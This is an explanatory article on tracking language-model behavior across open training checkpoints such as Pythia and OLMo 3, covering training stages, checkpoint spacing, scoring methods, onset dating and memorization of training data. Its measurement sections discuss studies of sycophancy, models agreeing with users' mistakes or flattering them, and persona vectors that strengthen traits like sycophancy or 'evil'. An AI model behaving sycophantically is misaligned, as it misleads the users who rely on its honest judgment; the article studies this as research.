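# Studying Behavior Across Training Checkpoints with Open Model Suites

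## Training stages and the open checkpoint suites

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until it predicts real text well. Most developers publish only the finished model or nothing at all. A few also publish copies saved during training, and anyone can give these copies the same test to see when in training a behavior appeared and whether it lasted.

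Outside researchers could do little of this work before 2023, when EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of models designed for it. In the *Pythia* paper, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wrote that earlier work on how language models change during training had relied overwhelmingly on models or checkpoints that were not public. Later releases cover more of the training process, and the newest cover it from the first weeks to the finished assistant.

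### Tokens, steps and checkpoints

Before text reaches a model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed, with about 50,000 tokens for Pythia and about 100,000 for OLMo 2, a later suite. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, and "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion of them.

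Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step the training program feeds the model a batch of text and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual score is the loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in the batch and p is the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model expected what came. The program then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. In Pythia one step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run has 143,000 steps.

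A checkpoint is a copy of all of a model's weights after a given training step. Anyone who loads it can ask it questions or continue its training, though it may perform poorly. Developers usually put checkpoints on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, where each one is a branch of the model's repository with a name such as "step3000".

### The stages of training, with OLMo 3 as the example

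The steps above cover pretraining, the long first stage, but an assistant that answers questions goes through several more stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the OLMo 3 models, with 7B and 32B parameters, in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of their training.

Pretraining takes most of the resources. The 7B model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, mostly web text along with code and academic documents. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, that is more than 97% of all the text used before assistant training. For the 32B model, pretraining and the two short stages after it took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and everything later took about nine days.

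Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mixture. OLMo 3 uses 100 billion tokens: 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% "thinking" (worked reasoning that precedes an answer), 6% instructions and 5% text from PDF files. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. OLMo 3 then has a short extension on long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7B model, 100 billion for the 32B), which lets it handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. A base model, the model at the end of these stages, has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. If a behavior is present at the first checkpoint of the next stage, it may have come from mid-training.

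A base model continues text and does not reliably answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, in OLMo 3 by three methods in sequence:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) shows the model example prompts with good answers and trains it to predict the answers. For OLMo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it replies, the examples include long synthetic reasoning traces.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of answers to one prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, measured against the gap in the model as it stood when DPO began.
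- RL (reinforcement learning) lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and raises the probability of answers that score well. In open suites a program mostly does the scoring, for instance by running code or comparing a final number with the known solution; the abbreviation RLVR stands for this kind, with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3 Think also has RL prompts from general chat, where no program can check the answer so directly.

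Ai2 released checkpoints from within these stages as well as at their ends. The release is unusual because it branches. Ai2 trained three models from one base model: Think, Instruct (which answers directly, without visible reasoning) and RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO and goes straight to RL so that researchers can see what RL does to a base model with known pretraining data. A fork is a point where training routes split like this. Mid-training contains a less obvious fork, since Ai2's model card lists three checkpoints from trials of different mid-training mixtures, all started from the same pretraining checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens.

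A model's lineage is the path from its first checkpoint to its release. This path can be more complicated than a diagram of stages suggests, because developers sometimes average the weights of several runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OLMo 2 7B base model is the average of three mid-training runs that used the same kind of data in different orders, and that the 13B and 32B versions average four. The released weights are therefore not a checkpoint from any single run. The OLMo 3 32B model also contains averages of this kind, but the OLMo 3 7B model has none, which makes it easier to study step by step.

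The starting point of a stage also needs checking. The Instruct column of Ai2's model card lists the base model, then SFT. But *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, a public repository that follows the same recipe, starts this stage from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and cites the OLMo 3 paper for that choice. If that is right, the Instruct model was also trained on the Think SFT examples, and the two models diverged after Think SFT, not at the base model.

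Developers can also extend a lineage after release. After the November release, Ai2 resumed the RL run of the 32B Think model for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, and it released the result in December 2025 as OLMo 3.1 Think. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, reports a gain of more than 20 points on one instruction-following benchmark. The November model, which Ai2 had presented as finished, is therefore an intermediate point in a longer run.

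### What Pythia was built to do

OLMo 3 is meant to be a good model with an open training history, whereas Biderman and colleagues built Pythia primarily for its training history. They wanted a suite whose models span several orders of magnitude in size, train on the same data in the same order, and have public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They surveyed the model families in common use and found none with all three properties. They also counted the checkpoints available for the model with the fewest in each family, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. Every Pythia model has 154.

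The Pythia suite has eight model sizes (70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters). EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English collection of 22 sources that range from academic papers to film subtitles and computer code, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Each of the 16 models was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the standard models did not complete a full pass through it. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes. Researchers can therefore compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass begins, near step 99,000 (207 billion divided by the number of tokens per step).

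Later studies rely most on the fixed order of the training data. At step 50,000, the 70M and 12B models have trained on exactly the same text, so differences between them come from size and from settings that go with size, such as the learning rate. EleutherAI also released a tool that reproduces the contents of every batch, so researchers can find out exactly what a model had trained on by any step. The first paper used this in demonstrations on verbatim memorization, term frequency in the data, and the effect of replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of training.

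These choices went against some ordinary good practice. Pythia uses one batch size for all models, although many developers would choose smaller batches for small models, and one arrangement of layers that others had advised against below 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues expected the small models to perform worse as a result, but found that their models matched OPT models of the same size. An early version of the suite had small inconsistencies between model sizes, in batch size and in the final learning rate, so EleutherAI retrained the whole suite. The benchmark scores did not change, according to *pythia-12b*, EleutherAI's documentation page for the model. EleutherAI added the earliest checkpoints during this retraining.

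### Why the first checkpoints lie so close together

Pythia's 154 checkpoints are step 0 (the random weights before training), ten at log-spaced steps, doubling from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start of training. At step 0 its output is noise. A few hundred steps later it has learned which tokens are common and which tend to follow each other, and after that each further improvement takes more text than the last. If checkpoints were saved only every 1,000 steps, there would be none between the untrained model and one trained on 2.1 billion tokens. Doublings measure the distance between checkpoints better than steps do. The amount of training doubles nine times from step 1 to step 512 but only about seven times from step 1,000 to step 143,000, so by this measure the first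 stretch is longer, even though it contains less than half a percent of the tokens.

The later checkpoints are evenly spaced, with about 2.1 billion tokens of training text between each one and the next, so counts of what happened in different intervals can be compared directly.

How much the early checkpoints matter depends on the question. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the output layer, the weights that turn a model's internal state into token probabilities. Much of the change it investigates happens around step 1,000, so 20 of its 32 Pythia checkpoints come from before step 10,000. OLMo 3 was among the suites considered and rejected for the study, because it has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000 and each of its steps covers about twice as much text as a Pythia step. Anything an OLMo 3 model learns in its first 4 billion tokens therefore has a recorded onset of step 1,000,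 since that is the earliest checkpoint at which a test could find it. This loss is minor for a study of flattery or refusals, because those tests need a model that can hold a conversation. OLMo 3 includes checkpoints of such models, while Pythia ends with pretraining.

### The suites side by side

Several other groups publish checkpoints, but differences between their series limit which questions researchers can study with each. PolyPythias repeats the smaller Pythia sizes with different seeds (the random numbers that set a run's initial weights and, in some suites, its data order), so researchers can tell whether a result is typical of training or specific to one run. The LLM360 project released Amber and Crystal, both 7B. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses them to compare training data, because Amber's corpus leans toward natural language and Crystal's toward code. Tülu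 3, also from Ai2, is a post-training recipe with a checkpoint after each stage. It starts from Llama 3.1, for which Meta published the weights but not the pretraining corpus.

| Suite | Sizes and tokens | Spacing in pretraining | Stages with checkpoints | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B, on two versions of the Pile; 300B tokens each | Step 0, doubling from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps | Pretraining | Yes |
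| PolyPythias | Small Pythia sizes, 14M to 410M, with further seeds | As Pythia | Pretraining | Yes |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B; about 1.3T tokens | Numbered series, roughly 3B tokens apart | Pretraining | Yes |
| LLM360 Crystal | 7B | A separate series for each phase | Pretraining | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B; 4.05T (7B) to 6.6T (32B) | From about 1B tokens onward (7B) | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO, RL | Yes |
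| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B; 5.93T and 5.50T, plus 150B and 200B in the later base stages | Step 0, then from step 1,000 | Pretraining, mid-training, long context, SFT, DPO, RL | Yes |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B in the first version | Major checkpoints only (version 1.5) | Pretraining and each post-training stage | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps, about 94B tokens | Pretraining and post-training | Yes |
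| Tülu 3 | 8B and larger | None: starts from Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RL | Post-training only |

Some entries are less certain than they look in a table. For Amber, the numbering in *Learning to Read Out* ends at checkpoint 359, while *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses a checkpoint 410 and places it at 1.3 trillion tokens. Plotting Amber against tokens therefore requires knowing which numbering a given copy follows. Step numbers are also hard to compare across stages. The last OLMo 3 steps in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) are 1,413,814 for pretraining and 47,600 for mid-training. Dividing the token counts by these steps gives about 4.2 million tokens per step for pretraining and 2.1 million for mid-training, so a graph plotted by step would make mid-training look twice as long, relative to pretraining, as it is in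 tokens.

Releases also differ in how many checkpoints they include. The OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 series have enough to plot a behavior as a curve over training, and Walsh and colleagues mention thousands of checkpoints for OLMo 2. Other releases provide one checkpoint at the end of each stage, which is enough to show that a behavior changed during DPO but not whether it changed in the first hundred steps or the last. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of whether assistants reply in the user's own variety of a language, uses checkpoints at this coarser level. It follows OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final assistant, and Tülu 3 8B from its SFT checkpoint onward.

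As of October 2026, the newest of these releases is Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss AI initiative, which extends an openly documented text model to images and reasoning. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its major intermediate checkpoints are branches of the two final models' repositories, each post-training stage has its own repository, and all the training data can be downloaded. Users must accept a usage policy to get the weights. Instella-MoE, released a month earlier, was trained entirely on AMD hardware. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights on any one token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage from pretraining to RL. In March, Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid 7B, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones. Ai2 (2026) reports that it reached OLMo 3's accuracy on a common knowledge test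 after training on 49% fewer tokens.

Newer suites have not replaced the older ones. The October 2026 studies above still use Pythia for its controlled design and OLMo 2 because it is a competent model with early checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which compares models with recordings of human brains, used OLMo 2 7B because, to its authors' knowledge, no better model under 10 billion parameters came with enough checkpoints.

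### Two finished models, or one lineage

If a researcher gives the same questions to Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B Instruct and finds that one agrees with users' mistakes much more often, the scores alone can't show why. The models differ in almost everything, including pretraining corpus, tokenizer, architecture, post-training examples and length of the RL stage, and any of these differences could be responsible. Comparisons between open suites have the same problem. *Learning to Read Out* treats OLMo 2 as a separate check on its Pythia results rather than as another Pythia size, because the two suites differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule.

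Now suppose the researcher follows one of the two models back through its checkpoints. The architecture and tokenizer stay the same, and each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before. A known stretch of training separates neighboring checkpoints, and in a suite with open data the researcher can read the text used in it. If the model rarely agrees with mistakes at the end of pretraining or after SFT but often does after DPO, the researcher can look for an explanation in the preference pairs. This comparison doesn't prove a cause, because other things also change along a lineage, such as the learning rate, and it covers only one training run.

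Checkpoints also show changes during training that an end-to-end comparison misses. Two assistants may agree with mistakes equally often at the end of training, even if one never did so more often and the other did so much more often after SFT, then lost most of the habit during RL. A developer who wants to reuse either SFT stage, or to stop the RL run early to save money, would need to know which assistant had the habit after SFT.

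Forks combine the two kinds of comparison. OLMo 3 Think and OLMo 3 RL-Zero share the first part of their training, so any difference between them arose after their training diverged. With public checkpoints, researchers can create their own forks by loading the weights from some step, resuming training with one thing changed, and comparing the result with the original run. The pronoun experiment on Pythia worked this way, and it needed the exact order of the original data as well as the weights.

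## How a behavior is measured from one checkpoint to the next

A checkpoint study produces a trajectory, the scores on one test at successive checkpoints of a lineage. Researchers choose the checkpoints, write a test that works on all of them, score each output, and plot the scores against the amount of training. Many then report an onset, the earliest checkpoint at which the behavior meets a stated criterion. These choices can shift an onset by a factor of ten or make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump.

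### Which checkpoints to test

Ai2 saved a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B about every 4 billion tokens, or roughly 1,400 during pretraining alone. Few researchers test them all, because each one is a separate download (about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) and needs a full run of the test. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested 17. They took ten of these from the first 126 billion tokens, about 2% of the run, because they expected most of the change there. The later gaps are wide, and one runs from 3.0 trillion to 5.9 trillion tokens. If the scores on either side of that gap were similar, the researchers would have little reason to test the roughly 700 public checkpoints inside it, and they would miss any behavior that appeared and disappeared there.

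Outside researchers cannot measure a behavior between the checkpoints that a developer releases. Apertus 8B, for example, has public checkpoints only about every 210 billion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that make a trait such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user without good reason) stronger when added. They first obtained these vectors at about 13 billion tokens in OLMo 3 7B. In Apertus, they obtained them at the first checkpoint they could load, at 210 billion tokens. The paper gives these points as 0.22% of pretraining for OLMo 3 and 1.4% for Apertus. The Apertus figure is only the position of its first public checkpoint, so the vectors may have formed at 13 billion tokens there too.

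Wide spacing also hides reversals. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found test scores in OLMo 3 32B that collapse and recover within about 40 billion tokens, which is short enough to fit between two Apertus checkpoints. Spacing also limits studies of the order in which skills appear, because skills that appear between the same two checkpoints can't be ordered. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* samples about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model. The paper describes this as one every 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

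### A test for a model that cannot chat

Tests of dispositions such as sycophancy are usually written as chats. The researcher wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, often adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the assistant), and expects the reply to end. A base model, which only continues text, may instead extend the user's message, invent another question, or run on indefinitely. For this reason, Moskvoretskii and colleagues cut off every continuation at 64 tokens.

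Early checkpoints also have a weak command of language. After 21 billion tokens, OLMo 3 7B continued the words "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" with "he would be producing a lot of things that nobody else could produce." The continuation is grammatical but gives almost no information about how Alex treats his competitors.

The usual remedy is to write the test as a kind of text that pretraining already contains. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and wrote each conversation as plain lines beginning with "User" or "Assistant". Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote the test in the third person. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex, who in one version tries to please everyone and in another gives honest opinions. They then turned each question into an unfinished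 sentence about him, such as one about what he would do if he found his neighbor's lost wallet. For the trait they call evil, they also tried short dialogues and stories. On the finished base model, 72% of the generated pairs were usable with the character description, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues.

Worked examples help too. Wen and colleagues put between 4 and 102 questions with answers before most of their test questions, so that the model can infer the task from the examples without needing to follow an instruction.

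The format affects the result, though. When Huang and Cai retold their conversations as narration, every post-trained checkpoint they compared yielded less to the user. For OLMo 3 7B, how much the model yielded on a question in narration also poorly predicted how much it yielded on that question in plain dialogue (correlations from −0.30 to 0.47). Plain dialogue and a model's own chat format are more alike, but they agreed well in only 11 of 17 released models, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. In the other six, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.54. A curve from pretraining to release therefore requires a compromise, because the format that a base model can read is not the one in which people use the finished assistant.

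Comparing checkpoints requires, at the least, that the test stay the same, and this can be hard. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much a trait increased in the model's text when they added the persona vector at a set strength. For the evil trait, a strength of 0.5 made the text incoherent for Apertus checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, so they used 0.2 for those checkpoints and 0.5 for later ones. The measured effect rises from 14.5 points at 4.2 trillion tokens to 32.9 points at 6.0 trillion, on a 100-point scale. Because the strength also changed between these two checkpoints, we can't tell from these numbers whether the model itself changed.

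### Turning an answer into a number

One way to score a checkpoint is to have a person, a program or another language model grade its replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and two people who checked pairs of its clearly high and clearly low scores agreed with it 91% of the time. Judge models can disagree with each other, which matters more for subtle traits. This method measures what the model actually writes, but early checkpoints often produce nothing that a judge can grade, and a small sample gives a coarse score. With 21 replies per question, the usual count in Huang and Cai's study, the score moves in steps of about five percentage points.

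The alternative is to fix the possible answers in advance and read their probabilities. Huang and Cai show the model a short account of something a person did and ask whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. The answer has to follow the word "FINAL" and a colon, and they look only at the probabilities of the two verdict words in that position:

P = p(wrong) / (p(wrong) + p(acceptable)).

P can be calculated for every checkpoint, including those that would ramble if left to write. But P doesn't measure how likely either word was. If a checkpoint gives "wrong" a probability of 0.0002 and "acceptable" 0.0001, P is 67%, although the model would almost never write either. Huang and Cai therefore compared the probabilities with sampled replies at selected checkpoints. On a set of factual claims, the two methods' estimates of how much each question moved the model correlated at 0.92 for OLMo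 3 7B Instruct after SFT. The correlation was only 0.51 for the Think model after SFT, but they had sampled its replies without the reasoning it normally does first.

The order of the options is another source of error, since a model may favor whichever comes first. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the probability of "wrong" differed by only 0.12 on average between the two orders. But the difference had a standard deviation of 0.56 across questions, so for many questions the order affected the answer more than the story did. Huang and Cai ran both orders and averaged the results.

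To compare individual questions, they also converted probabilities to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). If a user's objection adds 1 to the log-odds that a model changes its answer, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 95% rises only to 98%. On the probability scale, the objection appears to have little effect on the second question, although it changes the log-odds by the same amount in both.

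### Could the checkpoint understand the question?

A score can change because the model behaves differently or because it has become able to do the test. If a checkpoint picks between "wrong" and "acceptable" at random, its sycophancy score, meaning how far a user's objection moves its answer, will be near zero. A later checkpoint could get the same score because it understands the question and holds to its view.

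Huang and Cai screen for this with 102 stories whose answers are known. They require an AUC of at least 0.8, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong act a higher "wrong" score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. For checkpoints they added later, they also tested whether the model responds to the word "not", because a checkpoint that repeats the last verdict word in the conversation would appear to defer to the user but would make the same choice when the user says "not acceptable". Checkpoints that fail the screen appear as hollow points on the graphs, and Huang and Cai leave them out when describing trends.

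Huang and Cai report that sycophancy rises during OLMo 3's mid-training. Early OLMo 3 checkpoints fail the screen in chat format, so the evidence for this rise comes only from plain dialogue.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead filter the generated text, keeping a continuation only if the judge scores it above 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the trait. This lets them distinguish incoherent text from coherent text that lacks the trait, and only coherent text can be evidence that the trait is missing. At 4.2 billion tokens, OLMo 3 7B wrote incoherent text for all four traits they studied. At 8.4 billion, its text for the evil and humorous characters was coherent enough but didn't show the trait, while its text for the sycophantic and impolite characters was still incoherent. A character can also fail the filter after passing it, as the humorous one did when it passed at 21 and 29 billion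 tokens, failed at 38 billion, and passed again at 42 billion.

Where no filter applies, a control in the same format as the test helps. Wen and colleagues gave their checkpoints ten ordinary question sets alongside the tests on which scores swung. Accuracy on the ordinary sets stayed steady, so the swings are unlikely to come from the models temporarily losing the ability to read and answer questions. Huang and Cai replace the user's objection with a neutral remark as their control.

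### Steps, tokens or share of training

Training steps are the most convenient horizontal axis because checkpoint names include step numbers, but in OLMo 3 those numbers restart at each stage. Step 2,000 of the first stage comes after 8.4 billion tokens, while step 2,000 of the second stage, mid-training, comes after about 5.94 trillion. A script that sorts checkpoints by step number alone would put these two side by side.

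The number of tokens per step can also change within a stage. The Apertus 8B checkpoint names, which include both step and token counts, show that a step covered about 4.2 million tokens for the first 1.4 million steps and about 8.4 million by the end. Those first 1.4 million steps take up 55% of an axis measured in steps but contain only 40% of the tokens.

Counting tokens avoids both problems and allows comparison between models, though only roughly because tokenizers differ. The scale can be linear or logarithmic. On a linear scale, ten of the 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints in the persona study would crowd into the first 2% of the graph.

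The percentage of training completed is the hardest measure to compare across models, because runs differ in length. Thirteen billion tokens is 0.22% of pretraining for OLMo 3 7B, about 0.09% for Apertus 8B and more than 4% for a Pythia model. Whether a behavior appears "within the first 1% of training" therefore depends on the length of the run as well as on the behavior.

No single axis covers post-training well. Adding SFT and RL tokens to pretraining tokens makes little sense, because an SFT token is part of an example answer and an RL token is part of the model's own attempt. Huang and Cai give every checkpoint in a lineage a column of equal width. This preserves the order of the checkpoints and shows the short stages clearly, but a steep stretch of the graph may cover a few billion tokens or a trillion.

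### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Some researchers had described abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the abruptness often came from the metric, because accuracy jumps while the probability of the correct output rises smoothly. The argument applies equally to a single model during training.

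A question with a ten-token answer might give credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, given the correct tokens before it, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance that all ten are right | Log-probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | −3.6 |
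| 0.8 | 10.7% | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | −1.1 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row. But a graph of exact success would stay near zero for the first three checkpoints and then rise sharply, while the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the chance in the middle column) rises in fairly even steps.

Scores on short-answer tests can also jump when the model changes only slightly. If a test counts only the option the model ranks most likely, a question can flip from wrong to right when the probability of the correct answer rises from 49% to 51%. The overall score changes more smoothly on a test with many varied questions, because they flip at different checkpoints, but not on one with many near-copies of the same question.

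An increase in success from 0.1% to 35% matters a great deal to someone who needs the whole ten-token answer, even if the probabilities changed smoothly. But the exact score doesn't show that something inside the model changed abruptly at that point.

Exact scoring also affects comparisons between tasks. A model passes a 50% threshold on a one-token answer when p reaches 0.5, but on a ten-token answer only when p reaches about 0.93. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* scores all its tasks by exact match, and their answers range from a single letter to a translated word in capitals spelled backwards. The study therefore does not rule out the metric argument, and the order in which it finds that models learn the tasks may partly reflect answer length. Answer length could also explain part of the agreement between models, since the same tasks have long answers for every model.

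Studies that use continuous scores are less likely to make a gradual change look sudden. Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the incorrect one, and the swings in their results remained. The swings also remained when the researchers plotted the scores against the computation used. Huang and Cai used probabilities and log-odds from the start. The persona study measures a trait's strength by averaging scores from 0 to 100, but it uses a cutoff at 50 to decide whether a checkpoint has a persona vector at all. A trait that grew gradually in the generated text could therefore seem to appear suddenly at 13 billion tokens.

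### What an onset date means

Written out, the onset is

t* = the smallest t for which s(t) > θ,

where s(t) is the score at checkpoint t and θ is a threshold. Suppose the test is reliable and the behavior, once present, stays. The model then crossed the threshold somewhere between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. For persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B, that interval runs from 8.4 to 12.6 billion tokens. For Apertus it runs from zero to 210 billion.

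The threshold can be a fixed score or a share of the model's own best score. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tries both. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, tasks appear in a similar order across pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). When the threshold is half or 80% of each model's best score, the average falls to about 0.5, and for some pairs it is below 0.1. The paper attributes this drop to relative thresholds being too easy for weak models. If a model never gets beyond 20% on a task, it reaches half its best at 10%, when it still cannot do the task. That is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but the result then covers only when tasks become doable, not when each model makes most of its progress on them.

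Noise also affects when a behavior appears to begin. In the persona study, adding the sycophancy vector to OLMo 3 7B first had a statistically significant effect at 12.6 billion tokens. The effect was not significant at 21 billion, was at 29 billion, and went back and forth until 126 billion tokens, after which it was significant at every checkpoint tested. The onset is therefore 12.6 billion tokens if it is defined as the first significant result, and 126 billion if the effect must stay significant. Here the earlier date is more convincing, because the measured effect was positive at both of these checkpoints and all eight in between, and a test with only 20 prompts will often miss a modest effect. Other studies need a stricter rule, because if a test wrongly passes 5% of the time, ten independent checkpoints without the behavior have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. One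 safeguard is to require several passes in a row. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* requires three in one of its analyses, with a threshold of 80%, and the models still agree on the order of learning, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Most onsets are upper bounds, meaning that the behavior began then or earlier. It may have begun between the first checkpoint that passes the test and the one before it, which can be billions of tokens apart. A model may also have a disposition before it can write the coherent sentences the test requires, or before the disposition is strong enough to cross the threshold. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that persona vectors may exist at checkpoints too early for their method. They call their dates "lower bounds", but by this reasoning the dates are upper bounds.

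An onset can also be dated too early, either because of a false pass or because a model can pass the test without the behavior. For example, a checkpoint that copies the last verdict word can seem to defer to the user. A better test of the same checkpoints would then give a later date.

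## When training text is memorized and forgotten

A language model can sometimes continue a passage from its training data word for word, which matters to people whose private details or copyrighted work are in that data. Memorization also suits checkpoint studies unusually well because its cause is a particular piece of text. If the developer recorded the order of the data, researchers can look up the step at which the model trained on that text.

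The usual test prompts the model with the first k tokens of a training passage and has it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. The model has memorized the passage if the next ℓ tokens it generates match the original exactly. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues set both k and ℓ to 32 and tested the first 64 tokens of each training sequence. They call these lengths largely arbitrary, since trying all reasonable ones would have taken about as much compute as retraining the models.

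Suppose Pythia's batch for step 40,500 contains a passage. The checkpoint at step 40,000 was saved before the model trained on that passage, and the one at step 41,000 was saved after. If the model can complete the passage at step 41,000 but not at step 40,000, it probably learned the passage in between. If it fails again at step 60,000, it has forgotten the passage. Testing only the finished model would miss both the learning and the forgetting.

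### Pythia's first answer

Researchers have used this dating to ask whether a model memorizes text from late in training more than text from early on. Biderman and colleagues expected that it would, because they pictured a transformer as adding new information to an internal space and then reworking that space. The model would have had less time to incorporate recent text. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early in training.

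To check, they went through the training data in order, in batches of 512 sequences, and counted how many sequences in each batch Pythia 12B had memorized. If position makes no difference, memorized sequences should be scattered at random, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ memorized sequences per batch, the chance that a batch has exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

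For example, if the average were two per batch, then out of 1,000 batches about 135 would have none, 271 would have one, 271 would have two, 180 would have three, and 143 would have more. The real counts fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well in both the ordinary Pile and the copy without near-duplicates. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization and that developers can't prevent it by moving text to the start or the end. They still advised putting sensitive text at the start, so that developers could detect its memorization in a partly trained model before the run ended.

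The fit is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares the distribution of counts with the theoretical one and ignores the order of the batches, so shuffling them would give the same result. A trend over training would show up only as a slightly wider spread of counts. If the average in the example rose steadily from 1.8 at the start of training to 2.2 at the end, the last batches would have 22% more memorized sequences than the first, but 136 batches per 1,000 would have none, compared with 135 if the average stayed constant. The Poisson result therefore rules out a large effect of position, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

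### Comparing with text outside the training data

Exact continuation has another weakness, which is that a model may complete an easy passage correctly without having trained on it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, therefore defined memorization as the difference that training on a passage makes to how well the model predicts it. Nobody can observe this difference directly for one passage, since the model either trained on it or didn't. They estimated it for groups of passages with a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period:

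τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Y_c(g) is the average log-probability that checkpoint c gives to passages from training step g. Y_c(∞) is the same average for passages held out of training, and g−1 is the last checkpoint before the model trains on the passages from step g.

The following invented numbers show how the calculation works.

| Average log-probability | Before training on the group | Just after | Much later |
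|---|---|---|---|
| Trained passages | −310 | −300 | −297 |
| Held-out passages | −320 | −314 | −309 |
| Gain of trained passages | | 10 | 13 |
| Gain of held-out passages | | 6 | 11 |
| Memorization, τ | | 4 | 2 |

Just after training on the group, the model's score on the trained passages has risen by 10. Its score on the held-out passages has risen by 6, so memorization accounts for the other 4. Much later, the model has forgotten half of what it memorized, even though its score on the trained passages is still rising. Comparing the two groups at the end would give a gap of 12, most of which existed before the model trained on either.

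The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the groups would have followed the same path without the training, which is plausible because Pythia's data was shuffled. The second is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the passage would break this assumption, so Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile and studied only steps up to 95,000, within the first pass through the data. They sampled 100 passages from each stretch of 1,000 steps and compared them with 2,000 held-out passages.

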